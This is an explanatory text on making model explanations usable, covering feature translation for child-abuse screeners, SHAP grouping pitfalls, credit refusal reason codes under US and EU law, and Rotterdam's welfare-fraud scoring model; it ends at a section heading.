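These are all self-reports. To protect privacy, the researchers generated the feature values artificially, so they had no real outcomes to judge the decisions against and could not measure whether the explanations improved screening. They also paired real descriptions with the artificial values, which may be why some participants complained that the two did not match.

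The comments were more informative than the ratings. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek and colleagues conclude that most of the confusion and distrust in the project came from the features themselves, not from the type of model or explanation. Some features had confusing wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse.

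### Seven properties of a usable feature

From this project and four others, Zytek and colleagues drew up a list of properties that a feature may need. Seven of them concern the people who read explanations:

| Property | What the reader can do | Example | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Tell what the feature refers to | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" |
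| Human-worded | Read it in their own usual phrasing | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Reason about it as something in the real world | Age | Logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | See why it would be related to the outcome | A car's horsepower, when predicting its top speed | The car's colour |
| Abstract concept | Recognise a familiar idea that combines several measurements | Participation in an online course | Hours of video watched |
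| Trackable | Find the raw data behind the value | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal | A filled-in value that looks like a measured one |
| Simulatable | Recompute the value from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | "Test grade over time", which could be a trend or a difference |

Few readers need features with all seven properties. Zytek and colleagues judged that the screeners needed meaningful, understandable and human-worded features, while the heart-surgery clinicians needed simulatable ones.

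A feature can be readable and easy to understand without being meaningful. One screener, for example, saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score considerably, and said, "I can't imagine [that] is protective." The feature may be a proxy, for instance because the agency tends to lack birth dates for parents it has rarely dealt with, but its contribution to the score isn't enough to confirm that. Better wording wouldn't make the feature meaningful. According to Zytek and colleagues, developers can make features meaningful only by choosing them carefully.

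### Translating the features back

Developers can restore other properties after training without changing the model. They can reverse the scaling of a value, as with the 14 overdrawn days in the earlier loan example, without changing the feature's contribution. The display can mark values that software filled in. A display that did not distinguish such values from real measurements had confused experts who monitored satellites. The display can also link a feature to its raw data, or add the counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total, much as metafeatures group Likes.

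*One-hot encoding* takes more work to undo. A linear model cannot multiply the word "infant" by a weight, so a developer replaces the child's age group with several columns, each of which is 1 for children in that group and 0 for everybody else. SHAP then gives every column its own contribution. In a linear model, this is the weight multiplied by the difference between the child's value and the average value, if "absent" means substituting values from other cases. For an infant, with invented weights and averages:

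| Column | Weight | Value | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 or over | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Age group | | | | 0.87 |

A screener who reads the rows separately learns that the infant's risk is lower because she is not a toddler and higher because she is not older. The screener wants to know the sum, 0.87, which is exactly the difference between the 0.9 an infant gets from the age columns and the 0.03 the average child gets.

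The Colorado model included both the child's age in years and a set of age groups, so one could contribute a lot while the other contributed nothing. In the sandbox, a user could change the age without changing the age group. The researchers merged such features in the display and summed their contributions.

### When adding goes wrong

Adding features' Shapley values together is less safe in models that respond to combinations of features. Suppose a model adds 6 points only if a child is under 1 and has earlier referrals for both neglect and physical abuse. All three features are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 2. If the display adds the values for the two kinds of referral, "earlier referrals" gets 4 and age gets 2. But if the software treats earlier referrals as a single feature from the start, referrals and age get 3 each. Referrals count for twice as much as age under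 the first method only because the database stores them in two columns.

The two methods agree for the three-feature loan model described earlier because its extra points depend only on pairs of features. Both give the missed payment and the overdraft a combined 12. The methods also agree for a lasso, which has no combinations of features except any that a developer builds into a feature.

A correct sum can also hide large contributions that cancel out. If neglect referrals contribute 0.50 and physical-abuse referrals −0.45, the combined count contributes 0.05 and looks irrelevant, although the model relies heavily on both. Adding the absolute values instead would overstate the combined contribution, giving 1.03 rather than 0.87 in the age table.

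Some explanation methods also vary the encoded columns one at a time, so they run the model on descriptions of people who cannot exist. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME can generate people with two occupations or none. To avoid splitting categories, Patel applied the explanation methods to 12 ordinary features, which the software encoded as 106 columns just before they reached the model. Otherwise, occupation alone would have had 15 separate attributions to add up afterwards.

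Developers can distort an explanation more seriously by simplifying a feature before they compute the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained an income model's prediction for one person twice. When they used exact ages, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and gave the same model the median age of each range, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A lender facing a discrimination claim could pick whichever version looked best without retraining its model.

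Patel repeated the age experiment with a different model and dataset, and measured how much the explanations varied from random sampling alone. The SHAP values for age shifted by more than this sampling variation in all six conditions, but the ranking of features hardly moved and the top three stayed the same. The large drop that Hwang and colleagues report may not be typical, though Patel's evidence comes from one model and 120 people. Patel also shows that the shift happens because grouping ages changes the model's inputs. With three equal ranges, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41, so SHAP explains its prediction for a slightly different person, compared with a slightly different population. A developer can avoid this by computing SHAP values from the model's original inputs and grouping them afterwards.

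### Did translation help readers?

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automates the translation. The software tracks four versions of the data: the original, the one the model uses, the one the explanation method uses, and the one people read. For each step between versions, it stores a rule for converting explanations as well as data. Some steps can't be reversed. If the model receives only a total number of referrals, for example, nobody can divide that total's contribution among the different kinds of referral. Pyreal then stops translating or skips the step.

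To test the result, the researchers showed 94 people explanations of two models, one that predicted house prices in California and one that predicted whether students would pass a course. Each participant saw translated explanations for one model and untranslated ones for the other, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Translated | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data, not in real estate (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
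| More experience with data, not in real estate (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Working in real estate (30), house prices only | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Translating the features helped the people it was meant for, but even they gave the result only a middling score. People with more experience of data preferred the model's own features, on average. Real-estate professionals saw little difference between the two, partly because each row of the data described a block of houses and some of them thought it described a single house, for which a total of 190 bedrooms makes no sense however it is worded.

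The difference was larger in the written comments. Of the 23 participants with little data experience who said what was wrong with an untranslated explanation, 21 had trouble with the features or their scaled values. One asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant. Only nine reported this kind of confusion with the translated explanations. People had to understand the features before they could question how the model used them. Participants made seven criticisms of the model itself when given translated explanations, for example that it gave too much weight to income, and only one when given untranslated explanations.

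The researchers then showed 20 new participants both versions side by side. The 12 with little machine-learning experience chose the translated version in 110 of 120 comparisons. Contrary to the earlier ratings, the eight with more experience also preferred it, choosing it in 61 of 80. As in the experiment by Rossberg and colleagues on understandable features, direct comparison produced a clearer preference than separate ratings did. Neither study measured whether readers had understood the model correctly.

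### How many features to show

The first version of the Colorado display listed all 400-odd features, many of which had a weight at or near zero. One participant complained that there were too many and asked for only the "material" ones. The revised display showed the ten largest contributions, with a button for the rest. The researchers did not compare ten with five or twenty, so ten is a reasonable design choice, not an experimental finding.

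Even a short list can mislead readers who count its entries. Five of the answers about trust mentioned the number of factors shown, with phrases such as "very few risk factors". That number depends partly on how the developer encoded the data, since an age group split into several columns can fill several lines. A ten-line list also omits small contributions, which may add up to more than any line shown. A display could give their total on an eleventh line.

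Zytek and colleagues also suspect that screeners would decide differently if the factors that lower risk came first, because people give too much weight to information that is recent or easy to remember. They did not test this.

### When there is no way back

All these translations depend on knowing how a developer computed the features. For a photograph, a developer may have only a one-way translation. A program can detect a smile from the pixels, but the label "smiling" does not determine a set of pixels. This is a problem for SHAP, which needs the model's output for artificial cases. To measure the effect of smiling, it needs the model's prediction for the same person without the smile, and no such photograph exists. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020), therefore required a way to turn the readable features back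 into model inputs.

Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, describe a method called Latent SHAP that needs only the one-way translation. It estimates the missing outputs from similar cases. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, an earlier version of the work, set out the procedure:

1. The software mixes parts of the photograph with parts of other photographs and records the model's output for each mixture.
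2. A second program translates every mixture into readable attributes, such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". The result is a table of attributes and outputs.
3. The software then makes new mixtures from the attributes alone, for example this person's attributes with "smiling" taken from somebody else. These have no photographs.
4. For each of these, it estimates the output as a weighted average of the outputs in the table, giving more weight to rows with similar attributes.
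5. It calculates Shapley values from the estimates.

In symbols, the estimate for a combination of attributes $z$ is

$$\hat{y}(z)=\sum_i w_i(z)\,f(x_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for mixture $x_i$, and the weight $w_i(z)$ is larger the closer the attributes of $x_i$ are to $z$. The weights add up to 1. If only two rows mattered, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate would be 0.65.

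To check the method against a known answer, Bitton and colleagues trained a simple model on eight artificial features. They used principal component analysis as the translation because it can be reversed exactly, which let them calculate the true SHAP values. With 200 background cases, the Latent SHAP values had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, where 1 means that the proportions are identical. Adding a small amount of noise to the translation lowered this to between 0.90 and 0.78. A simpler approach, computing SHAP values for the model's inputs and then translating those values, did very poorly, which shows that a formula for converting data does not necessarily work on SHAP values.

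The test measures faithfulness in a small, clean setting. It doesn't measure readability, since principal components are hardly readable themselves. Bitton and colleagues also applied the method to a network that judged whether celebrities' faces were attractive, with 39 attributes such as heavy make-up. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh with 50 background cases but fell out of the top nine with 150. Across many photographs, the explanations broadly matched the correlations between the attributes and the attractiveness labels. That is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that averages similar cases will tend to reproduce correlations. If earrings and lipstick nearly always appear together, the method has few cases for telling which one the network uses.

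The 2025 article adds a faithfulness test on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes, and gives examples from language and cybersecurity. The controlled tests can check the explanations against a known correct translation. The practical examples need the method because they have no such translation.

### Can a readable explanation be trusted?

People may prefer a translated explanation even when it misrepresents the model. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their example of race hidden under "socioeconomic factors" shows how a developer could exploit it. The participants who chose Pyreal's explanations had no way to tell whether the translations were faithful to the model, and the researchers leave a formal check of this to future work.

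One reply is that an untranslated explanation can also mislead. A reader who mistakes −0.58 bedrooms for an error has not learned what the model does, even if the number is accurate. The Colorado screeners also had little interest in how the model worked. They wanted information about the case in their own vocabulary, and used the score mainly as an extra warning. But when the score conflicted with their judgment, they still needed to know whether it had a sound basis, which requires a faithful explanation.

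How serious the risk is depends on the translation. For a lasso, an auditor can check rescaling and the merging of encoded columns with simple arithmetic. Arithmetic isn't enough for broad groups, because the total will be correct even if race is hidden inside one of them. The auditor has to see which features are in each group and what each contributes, so a developer should keep the original explanation alongside the translated one. Keeping the original is less useful with Latent SHAP. An auditor can compare "smiling" with a map of important pixels, but the pixels don't show whether the estimate for the missing photograph was right.

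## Credit refusals: giving a few reasons from hundreds of variables

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require a lender that turns down an application, or offers worse terms because of a credit report, to state its principal reasons in an *adverse action notice*. Official guidance discourages giving more than four reasons, however many variables the lender's model uses.

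In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for the reasons for a credit refusal. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, ran the project with Stanford University. As they describe the law, a refusal notice should help to prevent discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports and teach them to manage their finances. The lender has to state which facts affected the decision, but not how they affected it. It need not even say whether a value was too high or too low, so "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason.

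### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders fill in the notice with *reason codes*, a fixed set of short phrases. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has a sample list with items such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and lenders may also write their own. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. The lender chooses a comparison. Guidance allows it to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with the average applicant.
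2. Software calculates how far each feature moved the applicant's predicted risk away from that comparison, for example with Shapley values.
3. It discards the features that lowered the risk and sorts the rest by size.
4. It looks up the code for each remaining feature and prints up to four codes.
5. The lender adds any reason that came from a rule outside the model, such as a ban on lending to people with a bankruptcy on file.

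Regulators leave most of the details to the lender, and small choices can change the notice. Suppose that an invented applicant's features raised her predicted risk of default by these amounts:

| Feature | Percentage points | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Credit inquiries in the past six months | 3.0 | Number of recent inquiries |
| Age of oldest account | 2.5 | Limited credit experience |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 2.0 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
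| Months in present job | 1.7 | Length of employment |
| Payments 30 days late | 1.6 | Delinquent credit obligations |
| Payments 60 days late | 1.5 | Delinquent credit obligations |
| Payments 90 days late | 1.4 | Delinquent credit obligations |

If the lender takes the four largest features and looks up their codes, late payments won't appear on the notice, because their contribution is split across three columns. If the lender first adds up the contributions for each code, late payments rank first with 4.5 points and employment drops off the notice. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often group features this way, even for older and simpler models. They also ask how much information is lost when a lender reduces a model with hundreds or thousands of features to four codes.

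### The consumer bureau's circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand, and may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific reasons. The CFPB also told lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate the model, such as surrogates.

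Under Circular 2023-03, a lender could not tick the nearest item on the sample list if it did not match the real reason. If a model refused an applicant because of her profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules. The circular also discussed behavioural data. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped or what he bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop or goods.

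The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the agency's position as being that guidance that goes beyond the statutes is unlawful, and that the agency should reissue lawful guidance only if that is necessary to reduce the burden on companies.

Although the CFPB has withdrawn the circulars, the statutes still require lenders to give reasons, and Regulation B still requires those reasons to be specific. Under its official commentary, lenders must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), lawyers can still use the withdrawn circulars in court. But the CFPB no longer endorses the examples in them, so a lender that writes "purchasing history" can more easily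 argue that this is specific enough.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. The notice of reasons is not among the three subjects listed in the abstract of the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). But the rule removes the test for *disparate impact*, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more and the lender had no sufficient business reason for it. An applicant who learns that her choice of shops counted against her, and suspects that it is a proxy for race, has therefore lost one way to challenge it. NCLC opposes the rule, as the title of its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) shows.

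### Testing the tools on real credit files

Blattner and colleagues used records from one of the three national credit bureaus. Their sample included about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and their models predicted serious default within two years. Logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a larger neural network and XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, used 652. The larger models predicted better. XGBoost rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for logistic regression.

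The bureau insisted on hiding the names of some features. The software companies received only general information about these, such as whether a feature was a balance or a ratio. The results therefore cover only the search for the features behind a refusal, because the companies could not translate those features into reason codes.

Seven companies joined the project. Five of them identified features that had led to refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Each company and tool had to identify four features for each of 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a risk of default above 10%, the cut-off for refusal.

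Nobody knew the correct explanations, so the researchers tested faithfulness indirectly in two ways. For each refused applicant, they found another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, other features must have contributed to the refusal. They also changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recalculated the risk. The table compares the features named by the two main kinds of tool with four chosen at random.

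| | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger models** | | | |
| Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refusals reversed by changing the four features | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals reversed by changing the four features | 9% | 16% | 2% |

LIME did reasonably well on logistic regression and came out ahead in one test, but on the larger models it was little better than chance, possibly because its approximations are linear. The SHAP column covers only the four tools that picked the features with the largest positive values. Two other tools picked the largest values regardless of sign, which can make a feature that counted in the applicant's favour appear as a reason for refusal. With one of these two tools, the larger models would have accepted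 24% of the similar applicants.

The 4% in the first row is a good result, but it doesn't mean that four features determined the refusals. Two people with the same card balance probably also have similar payments, limits and histories, so the first test also includes the effect of these related features. When the researchers changed the four features alone, only 15% of the larger models' refusals were reversed, even with the best tool. Some of the applicants were so far above the cut-off that changing any four features might not have reversed the refusal.

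The tools also disagreed with each other. For logistic regression, two SHAP tools of the better kind shared an average of 2.4 of their four features. For the larger models they shared 1.8, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Two lenders using the same model but different tools could therefore give an applicant lists with more than half of the reasons different.

Blattner and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement disappears when features are grouped into broader families, but their figures support this only for very broad families. With 14 categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 out of four instead of 1.8. They reached 3.1 only with four categories for the type of loan. Two lists will often match by chance at that level, and a category as broad as credit cards hardly explains a refusal. The correlations between the features that the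 tools named are better evidence. For the larger models, these averaged 0.45 for the better SHAP tools and 0.17 for random pairs of features, so the tools were often naming different measurements of similar things.

### Reasons are not advice

The companies' second task went beyond what the law requires. For each refused applicant, they had to find changes, preferably no more than four, that would lead to acceptance within a year. The researchers told them which features could change in that time and how much each usually changed.

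| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants then accepted | Changes beyond anything seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

These are averages over several companies with very different approaches. One company's proposals would have led the logistic model to accept every applicant after four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had observed. For the large neural network, the most successful proposals got 73% of applicants accepted but needed an average of 538 changes each, more than anyone could make. In a model with hundreds of features, each one has little effect, so an applicant has to change either very many of them or a few by an unrealistic amount.

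The test may be too harsh because the companies did not know which features tend to change together, and someone who pays off a credit card improves several at once. It may also be too generous, since that person might do so with a personal loan, which would raise the risk again.

The named reasons were also a poor guide to what an applicant should do. Depending on the model, the two lists from the same company had no feature in common for 25% to 37% of applicants. For example, a 90-day late payment may be the main reason for a refusal, but the applicant can do nothing about it except wait.

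### Two variables with the same information

Better software can't remove the cause of the disagreement between tools. Take two features, the share of her card limit that an applicant uses now ($x_1$) and her average share over the past year ($x_2$). Both are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and their correlation is 0.9. This applicant has a value of 2 on both.

Suppose three lenders calculate risk scores as $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$, respectively. Each gives the applicant a score of 4. Because the two features nearly always move together, the three formulas will give most people similar scores and predict about equally well. Small chance differences in the training data can determine which formula a learning algorithm finds.

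Suppose the lenders compute Shapley values by replacing an absent feature with its average, which is 0 here. The first lender's notice then lists only current card use as a reason, the second lists only past card use, and the third gives both equal weight. Each notice accurately describes its lender's model, but they differ because of an accident of training. The applicant could easily conclude that one lender considers something the others ignore.

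*Conditional* Shapley values instead replace an absent feature with what one would expect from the features that are present. If $x_2$ is 2, the best linear guess for $x_1$ is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the first lender's model has an expected score of 3.6 even when only $x_2$ is present. Averaging over the two orders of joining gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[(4-0)+(4-3.6)]=2.2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,[(3.6-0)+(4-4)]=1.8$$

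A *grouped* Shapley value treats the two features as one from the start, so they join and leave together. Here are all the results:

| Score | Average substituted ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Conditional ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 4, 0 | 2.2, 1.8 | 4 |
| $2x_2$ | 0, 4 | 1.8, 2.2 | 4 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 |

Conditional values make the three explanations nearly alike, which suits an applicant who wants to know what in her record looks risky. But they assign 1.8 to a feature that the first lender's formula does not contain, which is awkward because the commentary to Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender's system actually scored. Conditional values are also hard to calculate for 652 features, because the software has to estimate what every combination of features implies about the others.

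Grouping avoids the false credit and gives all three lenders the same reason, which they could print as "high use of credit cards". Somebody still has to choose the groups, which is easy for two measurements of card use but harder for correlated features with no common name. For example, people with short credit histories tend to have low limits. A group also hides detail that may be useful, because an applicant can reduce her current balance this month but cannot change last year's average. Blattner and colleagues recommend, with "medium to high confidence", grouping features, but they did not set out to test it. If a model responds to combinations of features, the result also depends on whether the grouping comes before or after the calculation, as it did for the child-abuse referrals.

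### Two refusals with the same top attributions

Correlated features are a problem for counterfactual explanations too. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared these explanations with SHAP on 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, an online platform where investors fund loans to other people. A logistic regression with 12 features predicted default. Lending Club had issued all of these loans, so the study simulated refusals by rejecting anyone whose predicted risk was above 23%.

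Two of the refused applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4, would look alike to an applicant who saw only the largest SHAP values, because these belonged to the same features in both cases, with the loan amount first. Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15, but the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. "Too large" meant above the average, which was the comparison value for every feature. The lender would have approved Loan 4 if the applicant had earned an average income. The applicant for Loan 1 would have needed an average income and another change, such as a longer credit history.

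The difference between six and 15 comes mostly from correlated features. The model has separate features for the lower and upper ends of the applicant's FICO score range, although both describe the same credit score. It also includes the loan amount and the monthly instalment, and since every loan has the same interest rate and length, either one practically determines the other. If each pair counts as a single feature, the published lists shrink to four explanations for Loan 1 and three for Loan 4, which originally had the longer list. The loans still differ in practice, because the applicant for Loan 4 could have succeeded with a higher income alone and the applicant for Loan 1 could not.

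Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same ambiguity in Loan 4 as in their three-feature model when they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points. Before, changing either the loan amount or the income was enough to reverse the refusal. Afterwards, the applicant had to change both, but the two features' SHAP values for the decision stayed at 0.5 each.

Changing the comparison value can change the reason for a refusal. The researchers next compared each applicant with the values expected of approved applicants whose other features were similar, instead of with the average borrower. The loan amounts now looked normal, because similar people had asked for similar sums. Low income became the only explanation for three of the four refused loans they examined, and one of several for the fourth. The applicant for Loan 1 earned $9,065 less than the average borrower but $32,568 less than expected.

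American guidance lets lenders choose between comparisons, so two lenders could use the same model on the same applicant and lawfully send different reasons. Both comparisons are valid, but an investor deciding which loans to fund may want to know how a loan differs from the average one, while the applicant probably cares more about how she compares with similar people who were approved.

### What a refused applicant can demand in the EU

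The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but European law has no list of codes and no limit of four reasons. The CJEU interpreted this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the case of the Austrian phone customer.

The judgment, quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), requires a company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that a company might tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.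 It did not say which change to describe if there are 15 to choose from.

An American reason code alone would probably not meet this standard, because a code such as "Length of employment" shows which data the lender used, but not how the lender used it.

Companies had hoped to refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not impose a general rule that trade secrets take priority. The authority or court can therefore examine the details even if the applicant receives only a summary.

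The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, although the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores read that condition broadly. Two newer laws go further in some respects:

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can ask for | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |
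| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Human intervention, a clear explanation, and a review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with serious effects based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Postponed or disputed, see below |

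The Consumer Credit Directive matters most for loans. It applies whenever automated processing was involved, even if an employee approves each refusal. The lender has to explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants may also respond with their own point of view, and the lender has to deal with that response.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the assessment of creditworthiness but not the detection of fraud. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in consumer credit it will mostly fill gaps in existing law. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July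 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the same high-risk classification, so relying on it before December 2027 would be unwise.

### What use is a surprising reason?

One explanation for Loan 1 was that the applicant's income was too low, the share of available credit in use was too high, and the total owed on cards and similar accounts was too *low*. Owing more would have helped if combined with a higher income and a lower share of credit in use. The explanation is correct for that model, but it's not obvious what the applicant should make of it.

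The CFPB's withdrawn circulars and the surviving commentary to Regulation B both say that the lender has to disclose the real reason, however strange. If a lender may replace an odd reason with a familiar one, applicants will try to fix the wrong thing, and nobody outside the company will find out what the model uses. A surprising reason can also be the first sign of an error. An applicant who has never owned a car will see the mistake at once if the notice cites the age of her car.

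In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas argued that such laws solve only part of the problem. A notice can list the factors a model relied on, but people also want to know why those factors should be relevant. Without that explanation, they can't judge whether the decision was fair or see how to do better next time. SmarterArticles reports harsher criticism in some research from 2026. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

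The critics are right about advice, because even familiar kinds of credit data rarely produced a short list of realistic changes in the FinRegLab test, and unfamiliar data is unlikely to do better. Their argument is weaker about mistakes. Attributions can't show that a model is wrong to count shopping habits, but an applicant can learn from them that shopping habits counted, and she may know that the record belongs to somebody else. To recognize the mistake, she needs a specific reason such as "purchases at pawnshops" rather than "purchasing history". Notices therefore need to be more specific when the data is more surprising.

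The lender's own documents are the place to settle whether the habit *should* count. According to Blattner and colleagues, US developers must be able to show that each relationship in a lending model has an intuitive and defensible link to default. Some developers build this in with *monotonicity constraints*, which allow the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a variable increases, so that an extra late payment, for example, can never lower it.

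Such restrictions may reduce accuracy less than lenders fear. Four of the companies in the FinRegLab project also supplied six models of their own, one with monotonicity constraints and another with only 20 features. The results are anonymous, but even the worst of the six ranked a defaulter above a non-defaulter 84% of the time, so neither restricted model can have been more than about three percentage points below the unrestricted XGBoost model. Both restricted models also did better than the logistic regression with 44 features. A lender whose model uses 20 features has far fewer near-duplicates to choose between when it writes a notice, but the applicant still has to understand what those features are, and the bureau had masked some of the names.

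## Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam: variables that matter only in combination

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score each recipient from 0 to 1 on the risk that they were breaking the rules. Each year, officials investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. An investigation could involve a check of bank statements or a home visit, and people could lose their benefits over a small error.

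Most of the model's variables had names an official could read. But the effect of one variable depended on the values of others, so a list of each variable's contribution could leave out the reason for a high score.

### How reporters obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years sending freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only city that agreed to share its code. It first released the code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action.

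The city refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and instead sent a web file with a bar chart for each variable. The code behind the charts contained the records, without names, of 12,707 people the city had investigated. Rotterdam later confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. With the model and the records, the reporters could compute a score for any real or invented recipient.

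The model has 315 variables and 500 decision trees. Both publications and *rotterdam risk scores*, a separate description of the system, give these figures. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and each of Rotterdam's trees has at most nine questions. The city used *gradient boosting*, which adds trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model then combines the 500 numbers for a person and rescales the result to a score.

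### Notes that became ones and zeros

Fifty-four of the variables were caseworkers' personal judgements of things such as a recipient's appearance or ability to persuade others. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the software turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the notes fed into a risk score.

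Linking the 1 to the original comment, as some of the translations for child-abuse screeners did with raw data, would mislead readers here. They would assume that the model had used the words, when it had received only whether a comment existed. An empty field could also affect the score. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and when the reporters left those fields blank for an invented migrant, his score rose slightly.

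Another variable recorded a person's language as a number. About half of the people in the data had the code 0, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group. The reporters asked the city what the code meant, but the city did not know. An attribution for this variable could be accurate even if no one could say what it referred to.

### Changing one thing about everybody

To isolate the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training records, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. It did the same for other variables and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%. Some variables had to change together to avoid impossible combinations, such as a person with two children who is not a parent. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking variables in this way.

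Changing one variable at a time often gave different results from comparing groups. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters made everybody a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents have in common. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02, because other variables partly offset the effect. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a high-risk score about 2.2 times as likely.

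These tests show how the model used a characteristic, but not whether that use was justified. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the reporters could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. Age was the strongest variable, and young people received higher scores, but the training records included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Correctly telling someone that their age raised their score would not have revealed how little data supported this.

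### From an average man to Sara

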